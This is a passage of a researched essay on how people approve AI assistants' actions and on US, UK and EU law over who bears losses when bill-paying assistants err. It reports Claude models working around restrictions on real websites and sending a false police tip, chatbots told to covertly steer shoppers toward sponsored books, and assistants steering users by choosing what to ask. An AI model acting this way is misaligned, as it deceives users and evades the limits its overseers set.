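Harding and Taşcıoğlu (2018), in *Supported Decision-Making from Theory to Practice*, interviewed 15 people with intellectual disabilities, 6 of their supporters and 25 care professionals in England and Wales. They found that people got skillful help with everyday decisions, such as what to eat and wear, but much less help with decisions about money, healthcare and legal matters, which were the hardest to make alone.

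One case manager described a man with a brain injury who wanted to shower but answered "later" whenever staff suggested it. Staff began standing near the bathroom and asking whether he would like the green shower gel or the blue. He would say blue and go and shower. A care home manager had a resident who automatically said no to any question beginning "do you want". Her staff instead told him what they were going to do, and he could still refuse.

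These helpers changed what people did by changing the question they asked. The man with the shower gel had already said he wanted to shower, so the case manager could reasonably describe this as helping him reach his own goal. A salesman uses the same technique for his own benefit when he asks a customer which color she would like before she has agreed to buy anything. Records of the two conversations might look much the same. An observer would have to know what the person wanted beforehand to tell them apart, and the staff had learned this through long acquaintance and much trial and error.

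*Transitioning to long-term care for older adults with intellectual disabilities* describes a study in which people facing such a move did not see themselves as the decision-makers and deferred to staff and relatives. Harding and Taşcıoğlu may have heard less about such deference than they would have in private, because a supporter was present at 12 of their 15 interviews with disabled people.

### How often users refuse an AI assistant

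Much of the available data on approvals comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and concerns Claude Code, its assistant for programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the assistant's requests for permission to take a single action, such as running a command. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

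Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work with an AI assistant that asked them to approve its commands. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the idea that approving becomes a habit, though testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to approve requests from the start.

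The testers were working on code that was not their own, so they had less to lose than someone whose savings are at stake. But users working on their own projects also avoid permission requests. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point either bypassed them or told the software to stop asking about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

People also hand over more as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with use. Anthropic's summary, reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, adds that experienced users interrupt the assistant more often. They seem to watch for trouble instead of approving each step. This can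 work well for code, because a programmer can usually undo a bad edit, but it is less suitable for bank payments, which may go through before the user interrupts.

Users rejected 39% of the plans the assistant showed them for a whole job, compared with 3% of its requests to take single actions. Before the work starts, a plan describes what the user will get, so she can compare it with what she wanted. Some of the rejections may reflect changes of mind more than careful checking, but in both cases the user was making a choice.

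### Mistakes in work that looks finished

Approving a result is also hard, because a bad result can look like a good one. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six programming tasks with an AI assistant. The assistant's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a fault that an automatic check detected, and in the remaining two it had a fault that the check missed. The participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

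Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. A user's confidence that everything is in order is therefore poor evidence that she has checked it. The success rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. It was highest for a program that totalled a customer's charges, allowing for refunds and cancellations, so people may do better with bills than with more abstract problems.

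Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI assistants made no measurable difference. If the same holds for household accounts, someone who understands phone tariffs will catch more errors than someone who has only used the assistant for a year.

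Seeing the assistant fail did not make participants better at catching hidden faults overall. They caught 39% of those that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one, and they spent no significantly longer on the later tasks. A visible failure may have had a brief effect, however. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the assistant had done one task correctly in between. These numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. If the effect is real, a user whose bill-paying assistant makes one visible mistake and then pays the next bill correctly may soon trust it fully again.

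### How an assistant's advice changes what people choose

The tasks in both of those experiments had a right answer, but the best phone plan for a user depends on her preferences. An assistant can influence those preferences or hide information relevant to them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured this with 2,012 American e-book readers, who each picked a book from a catalog of 5,495, believing they would receive it. The researchers secretly marked a random one in five of the books on offer as sponsored and assigned each participant to one of five versions of the shop, four of which used a chatbot running one of five leading models of the time.

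| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
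| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column shows what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually sponsored, averaged across participants, with anyone who noticed no bias counted as zero. If participants had chosen at random, about 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Putting sponsored books first made little difference in either the search list or the chat, but what the chatbot wrote about them made a large difference.

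The labels reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The labels may still have a modest benefit, but more than half of the people who had been warned chose a sponsored book anyway. This weakens the case for dealing with merchants' payments through disclosure alone.

The chatbots praised the sponsored books lavishly, but success was more closely associated with adding doubts and warnings about the other books and with describing those books briefly and flatly. Salvi and colleagues did not vary these habits separately, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The pattern is similar to what the sister does when she never mentions the prepaid phone plan, though the chatbot could make the other books sound dull instead of leaving them out.

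Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the five versions, so people the chatbot had steered seemed as attached to their choice as anyone else. When participants learned what had happened, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade, but most of those who had kept it still wanted it. This weakens the favorable results of the supported decision-making pilots, which relied largely on how satisfied people were, because people can be satisfied with a decision that someone else steered.

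Still, most participants preferred a dollar to the book, so they can't have cared very much which book they chose. People may resist more when they are choosing a two-year phone contract or a pension. On the other hand, the sponsored books were selected at random, whereas a real advertiser could promote products that suit each customer well enough to be tempting.

An assistant might also steer a user by choosing what to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) explored this in a simulation without human participants. Suppose a phone company that pays the assistant's provider offers a plan with generous data but expensive calls abroad. The assistant could ask a user who calls abroad how much data she needs, but never ask about her calls. It could then recommend that plan as the best fit for her truthful answers. Neither a sponsored label nor an honest ranking of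 the plans would reveal the missing question.

### When an approval is a real decision

The human and software cases differ in pace. The nine people in Massachusetts each recorded eight supported decisions over as much as 17 months, or about one every two months, though they probably made many smaller ones that nobody wrote down. Some of Anthropic's testers handled more than 50 requests in one sitting. A human supporter who has known someone for years can also notice when that person hesitates and come back to the question the next day.

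A real decision for the user with two bills might be whether to pay a $389 electricity bill now or query it first, with last year's bill for the same month shown beside it. She knows whether she had guests staying or left a heater on, and she can refuse without losing anything else. A request to let the assistant open the electric company's billing page gives her nothing to think about. If she refuses, the assistant can't do the job she gave it, so she will learn to say yes.

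Requests of the second kind still leave a record that the user agreed. In Anthropic's experiment, 910 of the 1,053 testers approved the dangerous command. If the command had really run and caused damage, a log would have shown that a human authorized it, though the experiment suggests that few testers were reading closely. If courts and banks treated a tap on "approve" as informed consent, they would be relying on a safeguard that often doesn't work, and the approval would do more to shift blame from the provider to the user than to protect her.

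One alternative is to ask people less often and let software check the routine steps. Anthropic ran an automated check on the same dangerous commands it had shown to the testers. The check blocked 937 of them (89%), and the testers caught only 6 of the 116 it let through. Adding a review by people who were approving every step would therefore have helped very little. People who saw only the rare doubtful cases might have looked harder, but Anthropic did not test that. Asking less often may not be enough by itself, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

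Anthropic designed this comparison and sells a product that is more useful when it runs without interruption. The company's check also looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and buying an overpriced phone plan is none of these. Software can take over many of the security decisions that users make badly, but the choice between phone plans depends on what the user wants, so she has to make it herself or trust the assistant with it.

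Showing people their past mistakes may help them catch errors. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants how their first three solutions had turned out, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Every participant got this feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement. A monthly report that listed the assistant's errors as well as the bills it had paid would be an easy way to try this.

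The evidence for a waiting period is indirect. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they fixed it, they also spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. But repairing the fault also took time, and a forced delay does not make anyone read. In earlier interviews by the same researchers, one person described scrolling through YouTube while the assistant worked. A delay before a large payment might help more by giving the user time to cancel than by making her study the approval screen.

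Supported decision-making often involves a second trusted person. In Massachusetts, participants could have their supporters confer before presenting the options, or could consult them in order of preference. Many people involved believed that having several supporters reduced the risk of abuse, but Pell and Mulkern had no comparison group with only one supporter. An AI assistant's user could similarly require her brother's approval for any payment above $300. He would see perhaps two requests a year, and he would probably know that she didn't need a new phone. But she would have to let him see some of her bills, and a payment might be late if he was away.

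## How banks, courts and regulators have treated AI assistants

A second person's approval helps only if the user's bank lets her assistant make payments. In October 2026, several of the largest American banks refused to let outside assistants move money. In November, more banks wrote contract terms that make customers bear the losses if they use an assistant anyway.

### What the banks changed

Bank of America told CNBC on October 14 that it was limiting assistants' access to deposits until it had worked out who was liable for the payments they authorize, Albu reported. The bank wanted a human to approve any money leaving an account and worried that customers might not be able to trace money an assistant had moved. JPMorgan Chase told investors it would block outside assistants until it had built its own protective tools, because it feared "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands.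 By October 19, four of the biggest American banks were turning away assistants that logged in as the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Outside assistants could still view accounts but not move money on their own.

Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, described the changes to customers' contracts that followed.

| Bank | What it did | Who bears a loss, according to the bank |
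|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Barred third parties from logging in with a customer's credentials, in terms dated October 27 | The customer, even if the assistant did something she never intended |
| Bank of America | Warned customers on October 27 against giving their login details to assistants | Possibly the customer, subject to consumer protection law |
| Citi | Changed its user agreement in mid-November | The customer, even if someone hacks the assistant or it leaks her login details |
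| PNC and Citizens | PNC changed its terms in the same week as Citi, and Citizens emailed its customers | The customer, in similar terms |
| Wells Fargo | Added a section on AI assistants, effective November 24 | The customer, even if the assistant exceeded its authority |

The banks acted early. Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at the research company Forrester, said the firm's data showed that most people did not know what such assistants were, let alone use them.

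### The Wells Fargo agreement

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), a summary of the changes for customers, said the bank "may" treat an AI tool's requests as if they came directly from the customer. The agreement's new Section 15, quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), is firmer and says an assistant's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". Wells Fargo does not review what assistants do, and the customer bears the risk even if an outsider has manipulated the assistant with planted instructions. The agreement defines an AI agent broadly enough to cover a simple bookkeeping script that runs on a schedule.

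This is only a little harsher than the bank's rule for human helpers. Under Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), the version in force from May, a customer was already responsible for everything her appointed delegates did, including transactions she "did not want or intend". But each delegate has a separate username and password, and the customer can let him view an account without letting him pay from it. The bank can therefore tell his payments from hers and enforce some limits on him. If an assistant logs in with her password, the bank can do neither. Wells Fargo has reserved the right to block assistants and to make customers register them. Registration could be a step towards giving software a separate login too.

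The rules on revocation differ more. A human delegate's transactions count as authorized until the customer tells the bank that the delegate's authority has ended and the bank has had a reasonable opportunity to act. A customer with an AI assistant must also withdraw its authority in good time, keep evidence that she did so, and show it to the bank on request. She remains responsible until she notifies the bank. American Banker, which first reported these terms, found that Wells Fargo appeared to be the first bank to tie a customer's liability to proof of revocation.

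Suppose a user disconnects her assistant in its own app on Monday but does not tell Wells Fargo until Thursday. Under these terms, she is responsible for any payment the assistant makes on Wednesday. A spokesperson explained that the bank cannot always see when customers grant or withdraw an assistant's authority, because they can do so outside the bank's systems. That is a fair reason to require notice, and power of attorney law similarly protects people who do not know that an agent's authority has ended.

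It is a weaker reason to require evidence, because the assistant's provider controls the records, and if its app produces no confirmation, the user may have only a screenshot. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the information company Wolters Kluwer, asked what would happen if an assistant carried on after a customer told it to stop, and the customer could prove it. Federal law covers that situation better than the agreement does.

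### Safety and cheap deposits

The banks have good safety reasons for keeping assistants out. They cannot see what a customer told her assistant to do, and an assistant using her password looks much like a thief using it. Some assistants had already attempted transactions that broke bank policy, according to Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*. But an assistant can break a bank's policy while doing exactly what its user asked, so these attempts are not evidence that the assistants disobeyed their users.

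In October 2026, Anthropic reported clearer cases of unintended action, in which its Claude models acted on real websites during the company's own tests and internal use. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal.

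The Philadelphia case shows how slowly people may notice when an AI assistant misbehaves. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called unacceptable. A bank customer who took that long to notice a bad payment could lose some of her legal protection against later ones. The case did not involve a consumer account, so it does not show how often bill-paying assistants misbehave.

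The banks also have a financial reason to keep assistants out. The average American checking account pays 0.1% interest, and Albu cited a warning from the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that assistants could automatically move idle cash to accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined annual earnings.

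Banks are also building their own assistants. Colliander noted that Citi's new terms do not apply to the bank's own AI agents. This exemption could be in good faith, because a bank can test and monitor software it runs itself. But safety concerns alone would not justify refusing an assistant that could pay only two named companies, up to $300 a month, through a login the bank controlled. If banks still refuse such assistants once they have the tools to supervise them, their interest in cheap deposits will be a more likely explanation than safety.

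### When a transfer is unauthorized

Federal law limits the losses that banks can pass on to consumers. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and the rules that implement it, Regulation E, cover debit cards and most electronic transfers from personal accounts. If a thief uses a stolen debit card or password, the customer generally loses no more than $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and no more than $500 if she takes longer. She can lose more if she doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, because she is then liable for later transfers that the bank could have stopped if she had reported in time.

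These limits apply only to an *unauthorized* transfer. As the Code of Federal Regulations' *12 CFR 1005* defines it, this is a transfer that meets three conditions:

- A person other than the consumer initiated it.
- That person had no actual authority to do so.
- The consumer received no benefit from it.

One exception is that a transfer is not unauthorized if the person who made it got the *access device* from the consumer, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorized. An access device is a means of starting a transfer. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, gives debit cards and PINs as examples, and Wells Fargo's agreement also counts a username and password.

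Suppose a woman gives her brother her banking password so that he can pay a $90 phone bill, and he sends himself $2,000. The bank does not have to replace the money, even though he had no authority to take it, because she gave him the password. If she had told the bank the day before that he could no longer make transfers, the bank would have to replace it.

It is unclear how this applies to an AI assistant, because the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organization, and software is neither. A customer who gives her password to an assistant could therefore argue that the exception does not apply. But the same argument can undermine her claim, because the main definition also requires a *person* other than the consumer to have started the transfer. If the assistant is not a person, the transfer meets that definition only if somebody other than the customer or the assistant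 started it.

| Who started the transfer, in the eyes of a court | Likely result under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| The customer, using the assistant as a tool | Not unauthorized, so she bears the loss |
| The provider, which is an organization, using a password she gave it | The exception applies, so she bears the loss until she notifies the bank |
| A thief who stole her password from the provider | Unauthorized, so the bank bears most or all of the loss if she reports it promptly |
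| A thief who took control of the assistant with planted instructions | Unclear, because the thief never had the password |

If the assistant makes an ordinary mistake, the customer's best argument is probably that the provider started the transfer without authority and never received an access device from her. For example, she might have logged in herself and let the assistant take over the open session. A bank would reply that this still gave the provider the means to pay. She would also have to show that she got no benefit from the transfer. If the assistant paid a genuine $389 electricity bill despite a $300 limit, her claim would probably fail because the payment settled a debt she owed.

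The law firm Goodwin considers disputes between customers and banks "largely settled". Its *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) argues that a customer who shares her login details must bear the consequences, whether a human or software uses them, unless she had already told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures. Colliander reported that neither regulators nor courts have ruled on whether an assistant counts as someone to whom the customer gave access. Goodwin is probably right about simple mistakes by an assistant with a shared password, since the customer loses under both of the most likely readings, but it is too confident about thefts.

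### Whether a contract can move the loss

A consumer cannot sign away her rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. A bank's agreement can reduce her liability below the federal limits but cannot raise it above them. If a dispute goes to court, the bank must prove that the transfer was authorized. The new terms therefore add little to what Regulation E allows for personal accounts, because a bank can rely on them only where the exception already covers the transfer.

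Citi's term on hacking is the most doubtful. The CFPB says in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* that a transfer is unauthorized if somebody made it with login details stolen in a data breach. If thieves stole a customer's password from a provider's computers and emptied her account, Citi would have to argue that giving the password to the provider was the same as giving it to the thieves. The regulation's wording does not support that argument well, because the exception covers only a person who got the access device from the consumer.

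The CFPB also says that a customer has not furnished an access device if a fraudster tricked her into sharing her login details. This would protect someone who gave her password to a fake assistant that criminals built to collect passwords, but not someone who chose a genuine assistant that was badly made.

Wells Fargo's demand for evidence also matters less than it seems to. Under Regulation E, the exception ends when the customer notifies the bank, and she does not also have to prove that she dismissed the assistant. This answers much of Duffus's question. If she notifies the bank on Thursday and the assistant makes an unauthorized payment on Friday, the bank should normally bear that loss, whether or not she kept a screenshot. She would still bear the loss from a payment made on Wednesday.

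Under the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a bank can hold a customer liable for an unauthorized transfer only if it gave her the required disclosures.

Both Wells Fargo and JPMorgan say their terms apply only as far as the law allows. This makes the terms easier to defend in court, but few customers will know where that limit lies. Wells Fargo prints "AT YOUR OWN RISK" in capital letters, and a customer who reads that after a theft may not report it, although she needs to report it promptly to protect her rights. Courts may also get few chances to clarify the limit, because Wells Fargo's agreement sends most disputes to private arbitration and bars customers from suing as a group.

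Business accounts have much weaker protection. Regulation E does not cover them, so a freelance designer who pays her studio's bills from a business account cannot rely on the $50 limit. State commercial law lets the bank and the customer agree on a reasonable security procedure. Goodwin explains that if the bank follows this procedure in good faith, the customer is generally responsible for the payment even if nobody authorized it.

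### Credit cards and companies that accept assistants

A user is usually safer if her assistant pays by credit card. Federal law caps her liability for unauthorized use at $50, but the cap does not apply if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin notes that this exception is broad and arguably covers an assistant that goes beyond its instructions. The user can still dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, whether or not the assistant had authority.

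If an assistant buys the wrong printer with its user's debit card, the money has left her account and the bank may say she authorized the payment. With a credit card, she can refuse the printer and dispute the charge, and Goodwin expects the merchant to bear the loss in practice. This is hard on a merchant that delivered what the assistant ordered. It also tempts a buyer who just dislikes the assistant's choice to claim that delivery failed.

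Card companies have been more willing than banks to accept assistants under certain conditions. Visa requires a provider of assistant payments to register with its network, verify the user's instructions, enforce controls that match the authority the user gave, and keep records. A provider that follows these rules will probably avoid fines from the network, but its users can still sue it for exceeding their instructions. American Express went further by extending its purchase protection to transactions assistants make, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*.

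The investment app Robinhood lets customers use AI assistants, but under its terms the user assumes "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Robinhood keeps the assistant's money in a separate account, lets the customer set spending limits, and provides a button that shuts the assistant off. If the assistant could not borrow or draw on her other accounts, a separate account with $300 in it would still protect a bill payer well, because she could lose at most $300.

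The law is much less settled on disputes between a user and her assistant's provider than on disputes with her bank. Goodwin describes an assistant that books a flight matching every stated requirement but leaves only an hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch the connection. The traveler could argue that she obviously wanted a ticket she could use. No payment statute resolves this, so a court would have to decide based on her request, how the assistant interpreted it, and any surviving records. Goodwin advises providers to define the assistant's discretion precisely and to ask for confirmation before unusual payments.

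### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The best-known court case about AI assistants concerns whether a website can block them. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon's public dispute with Perplexity began in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). In March 2026, a federal judge temporarily barred the shopping tool from Amazon's site.

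The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that ban on August 4. Amazon had relied on anti-hacking laws, which penalize accessing a computer without permission. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reported that the court thought Amazon unlikely to prove that Perplexity's tool had "accessed" its servers in the sense those laws require. Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) described the court's view that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the assistant. The judges added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

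Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless" and asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on September 10. The ruling lifted the temporary ban but did not decide the underlying lawsuit, which Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) described in August as continuing.

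The same court took a stricter line in 2016 in Facebook's case against a company called Power Ventures. Facebook users had let Power Ventures into their accounts, but the court held that the company broke the hacking law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Comet is a browser that runs on the user's own device, which makes it easier to see the user as the visitor. An assistant that runs on its provider's computers and keeps working after the user closes the app looks more like Power Ventures, so the 2026 ruling may not cover it.

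The ruling also does not require a bank to serve an assistant. It makes one kind of lawsuit harder to win, but a bank can still block software it detects or close the account of a customer who breaks its terms. The court's reasoning could also hurt a customer in a dispute over money. If she counts as the one entering the site when her assistant does, her bank will argue that she also made the payment. That is a natural argument, but a court could accept the first claim and reject the second, because "accessing" a computer and "initiating" a transfer are different terms in different laws.

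### What regulators have said

American regulators have said little in public about who should bear these losses. Albu reported that Wall Street executives had contacted the Federal Reserve about the rapid growth in customers using assistants for financial transactions, and that the Fed declined to comment. Regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, and officials thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorize such systems and who is liable when something goes wrong. Privately approving of the restrictions doesn't help customers who have already lost money, and it leaves the banks to set the rules in their own contracts.

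A 2010 law gives consumers a right to obtain their bank data, including through a representative. In 2025 the CFPB began to reconsider its rule on this right and asked the public whether representatives should have to owe consumers fiduciary duties. If the CFPB decides they should, an assistant's provider that wants guaranteed access to a customer's data might have to accept a duty of loyalty to that customer. But the rule concerns access to information, and it would not settle who pays for an assistant's mistake.

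The UK and the European Union have more developed law on consent and liability, although it predates the widespread use of AI assistants. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU directive they are based on, a payment is authorized only if the customer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. A record that someone used her password is not necessarily enough to prove consent. Her share of the loss from an unauthorized payment is usually at most £35 in the UK or €50 under the directive. However, she can be liable for the full loss if she was grossly negligent with her login details, and a bank might well argue that giving her password to an unlicensed assistant was grossly negligent.

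The same laws give licensed payment companies a right of access that American providers lack. If a customer consents, her bank must let such a company start payments from her account unless the bank has documented reasons related to unauthorized or fraudulent access. The bank refunds the customer for any unauthorized payment, then recovers the money from the payment company if that company was responsible. The company must carry insurance or a similar guarantee.

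The customer must normally approve each online payment with a second check, such as a fingerprint, which would stop an assistant from paying unattended. Britain's *variable recurring payments* avoid this. The customer approves a maximum amount per payment and per month just once, and her bank then accepts payments within those limits from a licensed company. This closely resembles the $300 instruction. Regulators first required the largest British banks to offer these payments for moving money between a customer's own accounts, and the industry has since worked on extending them to household bills.

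Colliander noted that Germany's central bank expects AI assistants will be able to handle payments on their own. Under European law, a court would still have to decide whether a general instruction to "look after the bills" counts as consent to each payment.

### Two kinds of refusal

American banks once turned away human agents for much the same reason that they now turn away software. Accepting a power of attorney could cost a bank far more than refusing one, as Mrs. Davis's case showed. A bank that lets in an AI assistant may face a dispute over every mistaken payment, while a capable customer whose assistant is refused can still pay the bill herself. Refusing the assistant therefore does less harm than turning away the daughter of a woman with dementia, whose only alternative might be a guardianship. The smaller harm also makes it harder to persuade lawmakers to act.

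Banks have a stronger financial reason to refuse AI assistants than they had to refuse family members. A daughter who paid her mother's bills was unlikely to move the money each week to whichever bank paid the most interest. An assistant could do so for millions of customers, so banks might go on refusing assistants even if the law removed all of their liability.

Under the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, banks must generally accept agents but need not investigate them. Lawmakers could not simply extend these rules to AI assistants, because several of the rules depend on a human agent with a paper document.

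| Part of the power of attorney bargain | What an AI assistant would need in its place |
|---|---|
| A notarized document that names the agent | A digitally signed permission that names the user, the provider and the limits |
| An agent who certifies doubtful facts under penalty of perjury | A provider that certifies them and is liable if they are false |
| Seven business days for the bank to accept the document or ask for assurances | A check that takes seconds, with time to hold a suspicious payment |
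| Permitted reasons for refusal, including suspected abuse of the principal | Similar reasons, plus security faults in the assistant, but not the loss of cheap deposits |
| Protection for a bank that does not know the agent's authority has ended | A way to revoke through the bank, which then knows at once |
| An agent who must repay what he took | A provider that must repay, with insurance or capital behind the promise |

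Repayment matters most to the user. The Act protects banks by leaving more of the risk with the principal, who can at least seek repayment from her agent. If lawmakers gave banks the same protection when assistants act, and let providers disclaim liability in their terms, the user would bear the loss alone. The British and European rules avoid this for licensed payment companies by requiring the bank to refund the customer before disputing liability with anyone else.

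American states set the terms for powers of attorney themselves, but they could not set all the terms for AI assistants. A state can give consumers more protection than the Electronic Fund Transfer Act does, but it cannot excuse a bank from replacing money that the Act requires it to replace. Congress would have to change that requirement.

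## A bill-paying assistant that goes wrong, worked through

The rules on who notices a loss and who repays it are easier to compare when applied to the same hypothetical mistake. The user with two bills has told her helper to pay only Valley Electric and Northline Telephone, up to a total of $300 a month. In January 2027 another company, Valley Heating, mixes up two customers and emails her an invoice for a $280 monthly service plan that she never bought. The helper mistakes it for her electricity bill and pays it, then does the same in February and March. Her phone bill is $20, so the monthly total is exactly her $300 limit.

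Her real electricity bills go unpaid. On April 5 she opens a shut-off warning from Valley Electric and discovers what happened. By then Valley Heating has gone out of business and has no money left to repay anyone. She has lost $840 and still owes Valley Electric for three months of bills.

### Four human helpers

Suppose the helper is her brother, acting under the limited power of attorney set out earlier. It requires him to send her a list of payments on the first of each month, so she could notice the name Valley Heating on February 1, after losing only $280. Her claim against him is fairly easy to prove because the document names two companies and her bank statements show payments to a third. He might answer that he reasonably thought Valley Heating was part of the electric company, and a judge would then have to decide whether a careful person would have checked. If she wins, he owes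 her $840. She could bring the claim in small claims court without a lawyer, but she would be suing her brother. The bank would normally owe her nothing unless it actually knew that he was exceeding his authority.

Now suppose she cannot manage her Social Security benefits, and her brother makes the same payments as her representative payee. She may never see a bank statement. His yearly report would include the $840 in a total for food and housing, where it would look normal. SSA would probably never find out unless somebody complained.

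If somebody did complain, SSA would have to decide whether this was misuse. Paying for a stranger's heating did not benefit her, but her brother was trying to pay her bills, so SSA might treat the payments as a mistake. If it found misuse, it would try to collect the $840 from him. It would repay her itself only if its own negligence had led to the loss.

An organization that serves 40 beneficiaries would have more people who might notice, such as a supervisor who checks invoices against clients' addresses. An outside reviewer might notice too, but probably years later. If a bookkeeper had forged the invoices and kept the money, SSA would have to cover whatever the organization did not repay, and the beneficiary would not need to show that SSA was negligent. After an honest mix-up, she would face the same argument about whether it was misuse. SSA's guarantee protects her more reliably against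 theft than against error. A similar guarantee for AI assistants would have to cover errors explicitly, because most of their failures will probably be errors.

A supporter helps the user decide, but the user pays the invoice herself. Suppose her sister is the supporter and tells her that it is the electricity bill, and the user approves each payment. The user has the earliest chance to notice the mistake, because she sees the invoice in January, but she also has the weakest claim to get the money back. The bank only did what she asked. To recover anything from her sister, she would have to prove that her sister broke a duty, and misreading a company's name in good faith would probably not be enough.

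| Helper | What she can recover after an honest mistake | What she can recover if the helper forged the invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Agent under a power of attorney | $840 from him, if a careful agent would have checked | $840 from him, if he still has it |
| Individual payee with few clients | Perhaps nothing, if SSA decides it was not misuse | What SSA collects from him, or the full $840 if SSA was negligent |
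| Organizational payee | Depends on whether SSA treats it as misuse | $840, from SSA if necessary |
| Supporter | Probably nothing | $840 from the supporter, if she can prove the deception |

### The same loss with an AI assistant

Suppose instead that the helper is an AI assistant and the user has given it her banking password. Several large banks would try to block the assistant, and if they succeeded, she would lose no money but would have to pay her own bills. In this example, her bank lets it log in. A signed payment mandate listing the two permitted companies would have blocked the payments, but this bank does not use mandates, so the limit exists only in her instruction to the assistant.

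She could have noticed the first payment from a bank alert in January or that month's statement. Faisal reported that Wells Fargo's terms make her solely responsible for monitoring the assistant. If she disputed the payments, the bank would point to the shared password and probably win.

Her other possible claim is against the assistant's provider. She would need to prove what she told the assistant, which invoice it read, and why it treated Valley Heating as Valley Electric. Most of that evidence is on the provider's computers, and even if she proves everything, the provider's terms may cap what it owes her. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, a consumer guide from November 2026, recommends giving an assistant its own checking account with a limited balance and turning on real-time alerts. A separate account topped up with $300 a month would not have reduced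 this loss, because each month's payments fit within $300. An alert that named the payee could have limited the loss to $280 if she had read it.

She would be better off if she paid with a credit card covered by a promise that American Express announced in April 2026. According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the company will protect cardholders from charges caused by an assistant's error if several conditions hold:

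- The card is an American Express credit card issued in the United States.
- The assistant is registered with American Express and uses its software.
- The assistant has sent American Express a record of what the cardholder asked for, which she has confirmed.
- The purchase differs from that request.
- The cardholder has first tried to return the purchase, where that is possible.

Her instruction names two companies, so paying Valley Heating was clearly an error, and she has nothing to return. American Express would then cover the $840 and other reasonable charges resulting directly from the error, which might include Valley Electric's late fees. She might get nothing if she had asked the assistant to find the "best" electricity plan, because American Express may reject claims based on subjective requests. It can also change the terms at any time. Kiplinger named American Express as the only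 card company currently offering such protection, but the company describes it on its website as coming "in the future".

### Changing one fact at a time

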